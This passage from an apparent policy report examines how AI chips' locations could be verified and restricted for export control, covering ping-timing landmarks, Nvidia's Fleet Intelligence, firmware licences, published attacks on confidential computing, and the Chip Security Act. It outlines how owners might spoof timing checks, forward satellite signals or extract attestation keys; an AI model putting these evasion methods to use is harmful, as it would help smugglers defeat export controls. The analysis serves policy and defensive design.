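One landmark puts the chip somewhere inside a circle. Each further landmark adds a circle, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. If two landmarks are 2,000 km apart and the chip is within 1,200 km of each, the overlap is a lens about 1,330 km long and 400 km across at its widest.

In the guide's procedure, the chip's owner claims a location, and each landmark near it sends about 20 pings. The landmark keeps only the shortest reply time, because congestion can only lengthen it. A method by Sheng and colleagues (2024) then combines the results into a region, and still works if a fraction of the landmarks are faulty or controlled by an adversary. O'Gara and colleagues describe the underlying calculation, which uses trigonometry to find how far the chip could be from its claimed position in every direction.

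The guide cites two accuracy tests on ordinary internet hosts. Kohls and Diaz (2022) used 80 landmarks from a network of 3,500 nodes to locate machines in Europe with a median error of about 100 km, meaning half the errors were larger. Sheng and colleagues reached similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks. That precision would be good enough for a chip in the middle of Malaysia but poor evidence in Taiwan, where the strait is only about 130 km wide at its narrowest. A landmark right beside a Taiwanese data centre could rule out the mainland only if the whole exchange, including the signature, finished within 1.3 ms at fibre speed, or about 0.87 ms at the speed of light in a vacuum.

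Landmarks therefore have to be close to the chips, and the guide recommends placing them most densely near the borders between Taiwan and China and between the two Koreas. The cable route matters as much as the distance on a map, because some internet providers send domestic traffic through another country. If a chip is next door to a landmark but its traffic travels through a hub 1,000 km away, each reply takes at least 20 ms, and an honest owner can prove only that the chip is within 2,000 km of the landmark. The guide also recommends placing landmarks in data centres that connect directly to the owners' internet providers.

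A landmark registered in the wrong place is worse than a distant one, because it gives a small circle around the wrong point. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test on rented cloud hardware in which one of the 169 public measuring stations that responded recorded a round trip of under a millisecond, although its registered position was far away. Its operator had probably registered the wrong position. Software found the error by calculating the position that fitted the most stations and discarding the station that didn't fit. With only two or three landmarks, it couldn't have identified which one to discard.

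### Satellites and phone masts

Satellite positioning is far more precise, and ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* notes that it suits phones and laptops. GeoComply sells location checks, so it has an interest in the subject. But the signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out. Ordinary GPS is also easy to fake, though Galileo, the European system, now signs its navigation messages so that a forger can't simply make them up. The guide suggests that owners near a border could install antennas and use Galileo to supplement the pings.

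The antenna is a weakness, however, because it doesn't have to be near the chip. A satellite receiver works out its position by comparing the arrival times of several signals. If a smuggler recorded the signals reaching an antenna in Malaysia and forwarded them to a receiver in China, they would all be late by the same amount. The receiver would treat the delay as an error in its own clock and calculate the antenna's position. In a timing check, the delay from forwarding would reveal the cheating, but here it could go unnoticed unless the receiver also had a trustworthy clock.

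A mobile network can estimate a device's position from the masts it reaches, and some networks also time the signal. A mast a few kilometres away acts as a very close landmark, so the estimate can be precise. But the chip's machine would need a modem and an antenna, a smuggler could leave both behind when moving the chip, and a foreign operator would have to trust the local phone company.

### What has run on AI chips?

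Engineers have demonstrated the delay method on Nvidia's H100, using a prototype that IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calls rudimentary but successful. Transformer reports that the prototype's landmarks ran on Google Cloud Run, which rents out computing by the task, so a verifier might not need to build its own network. The demonstration shows that an H100's signing key and an ordinary cloud server are enough for the exchange. Transformer gives no accuracy figure and describes no attempt to deceive the check, so the European and American tests are still better evidence of the method's precision.

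In December 2025, an Nvidia official said the company's own optional software would estimate a chip's location from communication delays to Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* put the expected accuracy at about that of locating a device by its internet address. Nvidia made the software generally available as Fleet Intelligence in May 2026 and has since told cloud companies outside the US to install it.

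Nvidia's technical description from May covers most of the service. The owner installs a small open-source program, called an agent, on each server. It collects readings such as temperature, power use and errors, and sends them to Nvidia's cloud. It can also collect signed measurements of the firmware from the chip. Nvidia's attestation service compares these with the values Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. This check runs daily or on demand, but only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The H100 belongs to the older Hopper generation, for which Fleet Intelligence offers monitoring without attestation.

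All of this establishes which chip is responding and whether anyone has altered its firmware. The description doesn't mention a delay-based location check. The dashboard groups machines into "compute zones" that have a location, but Nvidia's enrolment instructions show that the owner enters the zone when setting up the agent and can overwrite it later. *Grouping and Tagging* adds that users can edit a zone's GPS coordinates. If the Malaysian company shipped its servers to Shenzhen without changing the settings, the zone would still read Malaysia.

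CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), relaying a report in The Register, gives a stronger account, in which the chip's built-in certificate signs a bundle of readings that includes network delay. How much this proves depends on who measures the delay. If Nvidia's server times a signed reply, the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server. If the agent measures the delay on the owner's machine, a dishonest owner could feed it a false number, and the signature would show only that the number hadn't changed since it was signed. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia hasn't explained how it will verify locations in audits. Until it does, it is uncertain how well Fleet Intelligence can establish a chip's location, though it provides good evidence of the chip's identity.

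### What does it cost, compared with sending inspectors?

Brass and Aarne estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million. Ansari says this assumes several dozen landmarks, with setup and maintenance over several years. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The estimates differ mostly because they assume different numbers of landmarks, which depend on how many borders the system has to resolve. Even the highest figure is about 4% of the value of the shipment in the October arrest.

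Governments could also send inspectors or require companies to sign sworn statements of where their chips are. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared these options with signal checks in September 2026 and found signal checks the cheapest, according to Infobae, which cites MIT Technology Review. Infobae does not give the cost figures. The ranking is slightly surprising because a sworn statement costs almost nothing to sign, but checking whether it is true is presumably expensive.

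Signal checks are cheap, but they can't fully replace inspections. IAPS points out that they reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Inspectors can examine a crate, but visits take staff. A video tour is cheaper but easier to stage, perhaps with AI-generated footage. IAPS suggests using timing checks for routine monitoring and sending an inspector when something looks wrong. That seems sensible because the checks are weakest at explaining a failure, and an inspector can find the reason by looking.

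### The chip that doesn't answer

Hoefer's remaining objection is that an owner can switch the check off. They can block the landmark's messages at the firewall or unplug the cable, and a smuggled chip would never reply. As with the blocked stop command, the operator can't tell why a chip hasn't replied. It might be in China, but it might also be broken, in storage, or in a data centre that its owner keeps off the internet for security.

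A few silent chips are normal. If 2% of the Malaysian company's 10,000 chips are usually out of service, Washington could infer very little from 200 silent ones, while 9,000 would justify an immediate visit. A smuggler could exploit this by taking a few chips at a time. The guide recommends a registry of chips and their owners, with a duty to report when a chip goes offline, changes hands or reaches the end of its life. An inspector could then ask to see particular missing chips.

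Isolated data centres need a different method. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location checks, proposes periodic on-site audits for them. A sealed landmark inside the building could also time the chips' responses without any outside connection, but someone would have to check that the owner hadn't moved the landmark along with the chips.

A chip's silence becomes informative once its owner is penalised for it. A legal penalty, such as a fine or a ban on buying more chips, would work on an established data centre company, which has a business to protect. It would do little to the shell companies that often carry out the smuggling, because they disappear once the chips have moved on, as the IAPS researcher Erich Grunewald told Transformer. A penalty built into the chip would still apply to whoever had the hardware.

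### From verification to restriction

The guide describes such a penalty, in which a chip slows down or stops after failed checks. It recommends waiting until tests have shown that the checks are accurate and secure, and adds that future chips may need better protection against tampering first. Fleet Intelligence can't slow or stop a chip, since its agent only reads data. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require verification but not restriction.

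An operator could build the penalty from the expiring licences described earlier. The chip sends a nonce to request a check, and the landmarks time its replies. If the chip is in the allowed area, the operator signs a new licence for, say, seven days. Otherwise, including when the owner blocks the check, the chip gets no new licence and falls back to its baseline ruleset when its old licence expires.

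With a seven-day licence, a smuggler would gain little by moving chips straight after a check, since shipping and installing them would use up most of that time. A longer licence, though, gives an honest owner more protection against network faults.

Such faults would be serious for a data centre. Suppose each chip is checked daily and one check in 1,000 fails by accident. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, about ten would fail each day. If the failures were independent and the operator acted only after three in a row, it would wrongly restrict a chip about once in 270 years. But all the chips in a building share its internet connection, so if a damaged cable forced traffic onto a longer route, all 10,000 could fail together and keep failing until someone repaired it. The guide's advice to wait for a consistent pattern over hours or days therefore helps less with a broken undersea cable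 than with brief congestion.

The operator can change the allowed area by editing a list on its own servers. The chips don't need an update, because the operator never sends them the list and only grants or withholds their licences. If Washington removed Malaysia from the list, the company's last licences would expire within a week. Adding a country takes longer, because the operator has to find landmark sites there and calibrate them before it can verify anything.

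The list could instead be part of a signed ruleset on the chip. To change it, the operator would have to send every chip a new version, and the chip would use rollback protection to reject the old one. This is slower, but the owner could read the new boundary before installing it. With a list on the operator's servers, the owner might learn of a change only when a licence failed to arrive.

### A chip that measures its own position

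Regular location checks also create a record of where the world's AI chips are. Hoefer warns that attackers could use this record to find sensitive sites. Timing measurements are usually too coarse to identify a building, but a very close landmark could narrow the position considerably.

Petrie and colleagues propose reversing the exchange for their sealed devices. The device contacts the landmark, possibly without identifying itself, and times the reply with its own clock. It calculates its position internally and signs only a limited statement, such as that it is in an allowed area, so the operator doesn't learn its exact location. Anonymity would also prevent a landmark from selectively ignoring one company's chips, although the device's internet address might still identify it.

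For this to work, the chip must store the allowed area, along with the position and public key of each landmark it may use. Adding or moving a landmark would therefore require a signed update to every chip.

Moving the clock into the chip also gives the owner another way to cheat. When the landmark does the timing, the owner can only add delay. If the owner can slow the chip's clock to half speed, a 12 ms round trip registers as 6 ms, and the maximum distance at fibre speed falls from 1,200 km to 600 km. The owner could then make the chip appear nearer than it is without copying its key or using a faster signal. To prevent this, the sealed enclosure would have to protect the clock as carefully as the key, or the chip would have to check its clock against a time source that the owner can't alter.

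## Could the chips now in use hold such rules securely?

The designs so far assume that AI chips already contain most of the parts an access rule needs. For Nvidia's chips this is largely true, at least on paper. But in 2025 and 2026 researchers broke closely related protections in the server processors that work alongside AI chips.

### What Nvidia documents

Petrie's case for a quick firmware lock relies on a passage in Nvidia's product brief for a version of the H100. The brief describes a separate controller on the circuit board that checks the chip's firmware before letting it start, with rollback protection and key revocation. Revoking a signing key makes chips reject firmware signed with it, which is useful if someone steals the key. Petrie infers that the H100 must also have permanent memory that an owner can't easily rewrite, because a rollback counter would be useless without it.

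Nvidia's other documents support this. Nvidia lists encrypted firmware, firmware revocation and countermeasures against glitching among the features it added by the Ampere generation, which preceded Hopper. Hopper added attested boot and an on-chip root of trust, a component that every later security check depends on. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes this component, in both Hopper and Blackwell, as a small processor that starts from unchangeable memory and has to approve all other firmware.

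Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* also warns customers of a rollback limit. On Hopper servers using Nvidia's security features, going back from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier is "not supported". This is consistent with a version counter in the hardware but doesn't prove that there is one.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together the H100's start-up from Nvidia's patents, its open-source driver and their own experiments:

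1. The security processor checks and starts its own firmware. The controller on the board, if there is one, checks it as well.
2. The driver on the server passes the chip two more pieces of firmware for the processor that manages it.
3. The security processor checks Nvidia's signature on the first piece and runs it. The first piece then checks and starts the second.
4. The chip combines a secret stored in its fuses with measurements of the firmware to produce an attestation key.
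5. The chip signs a report containing 64 measurement records. A verifier compares them with Nvidia's reference values and asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the chip's certificates.

The second step is convenient for an operator, because Nvidia could deliver an access rule inside an ordinary driver release. But the owner decides which driver to install, and therefore which firmware the chip receives. Rollback protection would have to cover both the firmware that arrives with the driver and the firmware stored on the board.

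Revoking a certificate in the fifth step only lets verifiers know not to trust the chip's reports. The chip keeps working, so revocation can't replace a licence.

Confidential computing has covered more of the system with each generation. On Hopper servers with eight accelerators, Nvidia offers a mode that attests all eight and the switches between them, but leaves the NVLink traffic unencrypted to improve performance. Blackwell chips also encrypt that traffic, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), and an accelerator releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. The encrypted clusters described earlier would need much the same features, although on Blackwell no outside operator approves the connections.

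However, the owner can leave confidential computing switched off. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that confidential computing features make it harder to falsify a record of what a chip did, but can't stop a developer from running other software without them. An access rule would therefore have to be in firmware that always runs.

Most of this published detail is about Nvidia's chips. AMD's and Google's accelerators have their own firmware and start-up checks, so a regulator would have to find out separately whether they could hold the same rule.

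### What remains undocumented

The most important unknown is the amount of spare fuse memory, which limits how short each licence can be. It is also unclear whether an H100's attestation report includes the value of its rollback counter. Without that value, an owner could show that a chip is running the new firmware, but not that it would reject the old firmware later. Petrie hoped that Nvidia could add the value to the report if it was missing.

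Gu and colleagues found other gaps. Nvidia's patents and one of its conference talks give different accounts of which processor on the chip handles attestation. The team also tried to read every location in the H100's main block of control registers, the small memory cells through which a server configures the chip. With confidential computing on, 99.78% of the locations returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. The team asked Nvidia to explain why these 1,042 remain accessible. They may well be harmless, but outsiders can't check because Nvidia hasn't published what most of the registers do.

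Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* reports that the H100 was certified at Level 2 of the four levels in FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. Physical protection at Level 2 mostly means that tampering leaves visible traces, which deters an owner only if an inspector will look for them. At Level 4, a device must detect an intrusion and erase its secrets. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* counted only four products with a Level 4 rating in 2025, all from IBM or Private Machines, and none was an AI accelerator.

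### Attacks on the processors next door

Nvidia's confidential computing needs a matching protected environment on the server's Intel or AMD CPU, and most of the recent attacks have been on the CPU.

In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue published WireTap, and researchers at KU Leuven and Birmingham published Battering RAM. Both are physical attacks on Intel servers that use hardware attached between the processor and its memory. Intel acknowledges that an attacker could use either method against data protected by SGX, its older confidential computing system, including the keys that sign attestation reports. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, put the cost of the attack hardware at $50 to $1,000.

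These attacks worked on servers with an older type of memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended the approach to the type used in current servers. They spent less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines with Intel's highest trust status. They could then run work with no protection and still pass Nvidia's attestation by presenting a report from an accelerator in a different computer.

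Intel told the team that it can't fix current processors with an update. Intel (2025) also repeated that its technology isn't meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind. That position is reasonable if the customer trusts the company that runs the building, but for an access rule, that company is the possible attacker.

AMD derives a different attestation key for each firmware version, so that a processor running old, flawed firmware can't pass as an updated one. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, published in May 2026, Shen and Qin recovered the secret behind these keys on an older AMD server processor, using only software and no physical access. They could then forge attestation reports for any firmware version. Such forgeries could deceive an operator who relied on the reports to confirm that owners had installed a new rule.

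None of these teams reported extracting the secret key of an Nvidia accelerator or making one run unsigned firmware. A licence check inside the accelerator's own firmware would have survived all four attacks. The attacks do much more damage to rules that depend on the CPU, such as those that rely on a report of what software a customer ran. Petrie's precaution against hoarding, in which the accelerator attests that it has used its earlier licences, would still work if the accelerator itself signed the attestation and the attestation named the individual chip.

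Gu and colleagues tested the connection between the CPU and an H100. They found that the connection encrypted the contents of commands but not all of the information about them, and that a hostile server might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands. This could be acceptable for a single-use licence, but it is more worrying for a complicated ruleset, where the order of messages may matter.

The accelerators' better record is only weak evidence that they are secure. Intel and AMD have sold confidential computing for longer, and researchers have studied their versions far more. Gu and colleagues say that Nvidia's is hard for outsiders to assess because its design is closed.

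### One chip or ten thousand

Because unlocking a few chips gains an attacker so little, Petrie gives priority to attacks that someone could apply cheaply to thousands.

Suppose the Malaysian company's 10,000 chips cost $30,000 each, or $300 million in total. If a physical attack took a specialist one day per chip, attacking all of them would take 10,000 working days, or about 40 people for a year. At $200,000 per person, the labour would cost $8 million. If the attack ruined one chip in ten, the company would lose $30 million of hardware. The attack would then cost $38 million in total, or about 13% of what the chips are worth.

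So the cost alone wouldn't rule out a physical attack, even a slow one. The greater obstacle for a smuggler would probably be finding 40 people with the right skills and keeping them quiet for a year. A government that already employs such people would find this much easier.

By contrast, a software flaw may be expensive to find but costs almost nothing to exploit on another chip, and the finder can sell it. Nvidia could fix the flaw in a new release, but an owner who wanted to exploit it wouldn't install the fix. Petrie notes that any chip whose rollback counter is still low enough to accept the flawed release stays vulnerable indefinitely.

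A single broken device generally matters little unless its attestation key is stolen. Chuang and colleagues could use one extracted key to sign false reports on any number of machines. An operator could limit a stolen key to one false identity by keeping a register of devices, since 10,000 machines with the same identity would look suspicious.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

The nearest precedent for a lock on this kind of chip is Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining with its own graphics cards. Miners were buying cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers, so in February 2021 it launched the GeForce RTX 3060 with a driver that detected Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. Nvidia said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing the limit.

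In March, Nvidia released a test driver for developers that accidentally included internal code switching off the limit on some machines. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating, and the cards accepted them because the driver was genuine. In May, the company began shipping revised cards that needed a newer driver, and it extended the limit to newly made cards of other models. Cards already sold could still use the withdrawn driver.

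Outsiders then defeated the limit on the newer cards as well. In August 2021 the developers of NBMiner, a mining program, recovered about 70% of full mining speed. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that it said restored full speed. The limit had lasted about 15 months, and the people trying to break it stood to gain some extra income from a card that cost a few hundred dollars.

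Petrie's licence would defend fairly well against the later bypasses, because it only has to count clock cycles and a program can't disguise itself from the meter. It wouldn't prevent a repeat of the leaked driver, since Nvidia could just as easily publish a genuine, signed release with the licence check switched off. Rollback protection wouldn't help either if the faulty release was the newest one. Nvidia would have to issue a corrected version and move the rollback counter past the faulty one, and owners who liked the fault would avoid both.

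The precedent may also make AI chips look less secure than they are. Anyone could buy a graphics card and experiment on it at home, but few hobbyists own an H100. Hopper chips also have security features that the 2021 cards lacked. But the reward for unlocking an AI data centre would be thousands of times larger than for unlocking a graphics card.

### Paying Intel to unlock a processor

Intel On Demand is a more encouraging case. Intel sells some server processors with certain features switched off, such as circuits that speed up encryption or data compression. When a customer pays for a feature, Intel issues a signed file for that processor. The owner loads the file, and the processor checks the signature, records the licence in its permanent memory and enables the feature after a restart. The processor can also produce a certificate listing its licences.

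This commercial product has nearly all the parts of Petrie's design. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* adds that the Management Engine, a small separate processor in many Intel CPUs, also supports this kind of licensing, as well as anti-theft features. A chip maker can therefore deliver signed permissions to individual processors in other companies' data centres.

Owners have no urgent reason to attack the commercial scheme, though, because the processor does its main job without a licence. A company that cheated would save a modest fee and risk a lawsuit from an important supplier. Intel can also tolerate some cheating, because it makes a profit as long as most customers pay. A licence that decides whether a $300 million set of accelerators works at all would attract more determined attackers, and the few who succeeded might be the ones the rule was meant to stop.

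### How long would a secure version take?

The published estimates differ widely, mostly because they are for different amounts of work.

| Task | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept for a firmware licence | 3 months | Petrie |
| More robust firmware licence | 6 months | Petrie |
| Firmware licence on new chips and some already sold | Within 12 months, in the best case | Petrie |
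| Enclosure that shows signs of tampering, for existing data centres | 1–3 years | *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* |
| Add-on processor and enclosure for existing chips, designed and tested | Under 2 years | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
| Full flexible system deployed by firmware or add-on parts, if integration is simple | 2–4 years | *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* |
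| Changes to all leading accelerator designs | 1–4 years | *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* |
| New designs displace older chips in frontier AI development | 3.7–7.9 years | *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* |

The last estimate adds the one to four years for design changes to the 2.7 to 3.9 years that older accelerators stay useful for frontier work after a new generation launches. The second figure comes from the research institute Epoch AI and depends on the world's stock of computing power continuing to grow at its recent rate. If growth slowed, the old chips would stay useful for longer. On these numbers, if a maker started work at the beginning of 2027, its new design would displace the old ones between autumn 2030 and the end of 2034. The old chips would still work after that, but they would make up too small a share of the world's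 computing power to compete at the frontier.

Petrie's estimate of months is compatible with these estimates of years, because he was estimating how long it takes to write a lock, not how long it takes to secure it against laboratory attacks. His figures also depend on the maker's cooperation, since only the maker can sign the firmware.

O'Gara and colleagues were more cautious in their report, which came out of an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They considered these mechanisms promising enough to develop but not ready to rely on. They wrote that effective use would need further research, above all on resisting physical tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states. They also listed cost, disruption to data centres and lead time as open problems.

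Sealing chips in enclosures is disruptive because it makes them harder to repair. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cites Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta traced 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. If technicians have to open enclosures several times a day, an inspector will struggle to distinguish repairs from tampering.

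### The chips already sold

A firmware update is the only option in the table that could reach existing chips without anyone handling them, but owners have to install it. Petrie suggests that a government could require the update by law or make it a condition of easier approval for future purchases, and that a maker could tie it to the warranty.

Like the legal penalties for chips that don't answer location checks, these incentives would work on an established company but not on a smuggler. An update to chips already sold would therefore mostly restrict owners who were willing to accept it. It would still help somewhat, because a chip with the update would be less useful to anyone who later stole or bought it. But it would also raise the price of chips without the update, and smugglers would look for those first.

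New chips are easier to control. The maker can install the firmware and advance the rollback counter in the factory, so the buyer never has a version without the rule.

### Whom could a firmware lock stop?

A firmware lock on a current Nvidia chip would probably be enough to restrain an established data centre company. The company could hire people to attack its own chips, but it would risk its supply of new ones, and too many employees would know for the attack to stay secret. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* similarly judges that software checks backed by confidential computing may be good enough for domestic regulation, because a major effort to defeat them would be hard to hide.

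The lock would also stop most thieves from using the chips they stole. Someone who stole a few dozen accelerators would have no licences for them and probably couldn't break secure boot. This protection would last until somebody published or sold a software bypass, as happened with the mining limit.

Large smuggling networks are the hardest to judge. They have the money for an attack and already know how to move hardware, but have shown no sign that they can break chip security themselves. They would more likely buy a bypass or get valid licences by deceiving the licensing office, which requires no technical skill. A firmware lock would raise their costs and make their supply less reliable, but it should not be relied on to do more.

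A firmware lock could delay a state but shouldn't be the only protection against one. A government can pay specialists for years, buy chips to practise on and accept losing many of them, and it doesn't need to hide the work from its own police. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states, even for the narrower task of proving which model a chip is running. If the US government mainly feared that a foreign state might obtain the 10,000 chips in Malaysia, it would still need inspectors to count them.

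## What do governments and chip makers now require?

In early December 2026, no general US law required an AI chip to report its location, stop working if it lacked permission, or accept new rules after sale. Congress was close to passing a law on chip location, and one congressman was planning a bill that would make chips check a licence.

People often use "tracking" loosely to cover all three powers. If the Malaysian company only had to prove where its 10,000 chips were, it could keep using them as before, but it could not count on that if Washington controlled their licences or rules.

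The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, as quoted in Transformer, recommended that the government "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features on advanced AI compute" to keep chips out of countries of concern. This recommendation did not require chip makers to do anything.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House version a week later. In June 2026 Huizenga offered a much-revised text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an addition to the annual defence bill.

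| | May 2025 text | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment, with a study due at 210 days |
| What the mechanism must establish | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern |
| Accepted methods | No list | Site audits, company certifications and pings from a trusted server, among others |
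| Study of ways to alter how illegally acquired chips work | Required | Dropped |
| Study of ways to verify a chip's workload | Required | Dropped |
| Further mechanisms that the Commerce Department finds appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |

In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), the list of accepted methods matters most for chip design. An exporter could rely on regular audits or inventories at the data centre, without changing any code on the chip. If an American company or its subsidiary keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal, the exporter could also use written certifications that all the chips are accounted for. The last named method is the timing check described earlier, in which a landmark server pings the chip. The draft also allowed any other method that Commerce judged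 able to verify location with significant confidence.

Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. The Malaysian company would probably not be eligible for certification, because no American company controls its chips. An American cloud company with a data centre nearby might only have to sign a statement.

If a check failed, the chip would keep working, and the consequences would fall on people and companies. Commerce could require a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after allowing reasonable time to investigate or repair the fault. Breaking the rules would count as a violation of existing export law.

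The main requirement would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It would therefore seem not to cover chips already running in Malaysia until their owner moved or sold them. Commerce could still verify where chips already abroad are and keep a register of each chip's location and current user. A future licensing office would need much the same register.

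The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would need about ten more full-time staff, at a cost of $12 million over 2026–2031. Ten people couldn't audit data centres around the world, so exporters and owners would have to do most of the checking. The Office's estimate of the burden on business leaves out the cost of the mechanisms themselves, because it doesn't count the conditions of an export licence as a new mandate. (An export licence is an ordinary legal document, unrelated to the signed licences that a chip checks.)

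### Does the Act rule out an off switch?

A clause in the June text specifies that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing here means location restriction). The Act also doesn't direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. Infobae likewise reports that the Act would show where chips are but would not disable any that smugglers had diverted.

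The clause is narrower than a ban, however, because a law that doesn't direct an official to do something doesn't necessarily forbid it. Within two years of enactment, and annually for three years after that, Commerce would have to study possible enhancements. The study would cover ways to prevent tampering and any other method it considered appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. Commerce could then require the enhancements it found appropriate. A future secretary might argue that a lock qualifies, and chip makers would reply that Congress plainly hadn't meant to authorise one.

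The same study would have to examine whether each method could introduce new vulnerabilities into the chips, and how much it would cost to defeat the method on a large scale. Both questions are worth answering before anyone mandates an update channel.

Any enhancement would apply when someone exports or transfers a chip. The Act therefore gives Commerce no clear power to send a new rule to a chip that is already installed and not being exported or transferred.

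The timetable is also slow. If the president signed the June text in late December 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress its first study in late July 2027 and publish draft regulations by late September. The location requirement would start by the end of 2027. The first study of enhancements would be due a year later, and Commerce could take until the end of 2030 to require anything that study recommended.

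### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*, which lists no vote by either full chamber. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast presented the bill as a way to keep exported chips away from the Chinese military.

Supporters turned instead to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress passes every year. In July, senior senators planned to include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills in a package of amendments to the Senate's version (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Tech*, 2026). The House had passed its own version without comparable provisions (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026), so negotiators had to decide whether the final bill would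 include them. In November, the Trump administration was discussing the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to include all three bills in the annual defence package. People familiar with the talks, cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, said that his was the last approval needed, that the bills had changed little, and that they expected the final version within days. Both chambers still had to pass it and the president had to sign it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The Chip Security Act was therefore likely to become law, though its final wording could differ from the June text.

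### The industry's objection and Foster's account

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. According to Infobae, which relays an MIT Technology Review article, the association called the requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible. Transformer reports that the association and other trade bodies had already written to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2025, calling the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asking for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. The 210-day study in the June text would partly meet that request, although it would come after the legislation.

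Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account of Nvidia's view. He said the company's representatives had said in private technical discussions that of course they could do it. He also said that they never put this in writing and that he didn't ask why Nvidia wasn't already doing it voluntarily. Nvidia did not confirm his account or respond to requests for comment.

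Foster's memory of a private conversation is weak evidence because he wants the bill to pass. The two positions may also conflict less than they seem. The bill accepts audits, so Nvidia could comply without having a signal check that a determined smuggler couldn't defeat. The association was presumably objecting to the signal checks, since site audits have already been tested.

Calling them "untested" was fair in March, when engineers had run the timing check on an H100 but had published no test against someone trying to cheat it. "Infeasible" is harder to defend, because the signing key is already in the chips and Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that a systematic rollout could take as little as six months. Critics of the original 180-day deadline pointed out that major changes to chip architecture take two to three years, but the June text allows a year and doesn't direct Commerce to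 demand new hardware.

### What Nvidia now requires

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced it would require neoclouds outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring software. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, like the Malaysian company in the example. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software is meant to verify the identity and location of chips for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery to make sure the chips are still there.

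This was a new use for the software. When Nvidia introduced it in December 2025, the company confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country chips were in, but didn't say whether it would help against smuggling, according to Infobae. The software is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), so the main burden on owners is running it and sending data to Nvidia.

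Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data centre chips, about as many as a single leading developer may use for training. The figure is weak evidence about smuggling, because the chips most likely to be smuggled may not be among those covered.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That would easily distinguish Malaysia from China, provided the chip's owner couldn't falsify the measurement. Whether the owner could will depend on an audit method that Nvidia has yet to explain.

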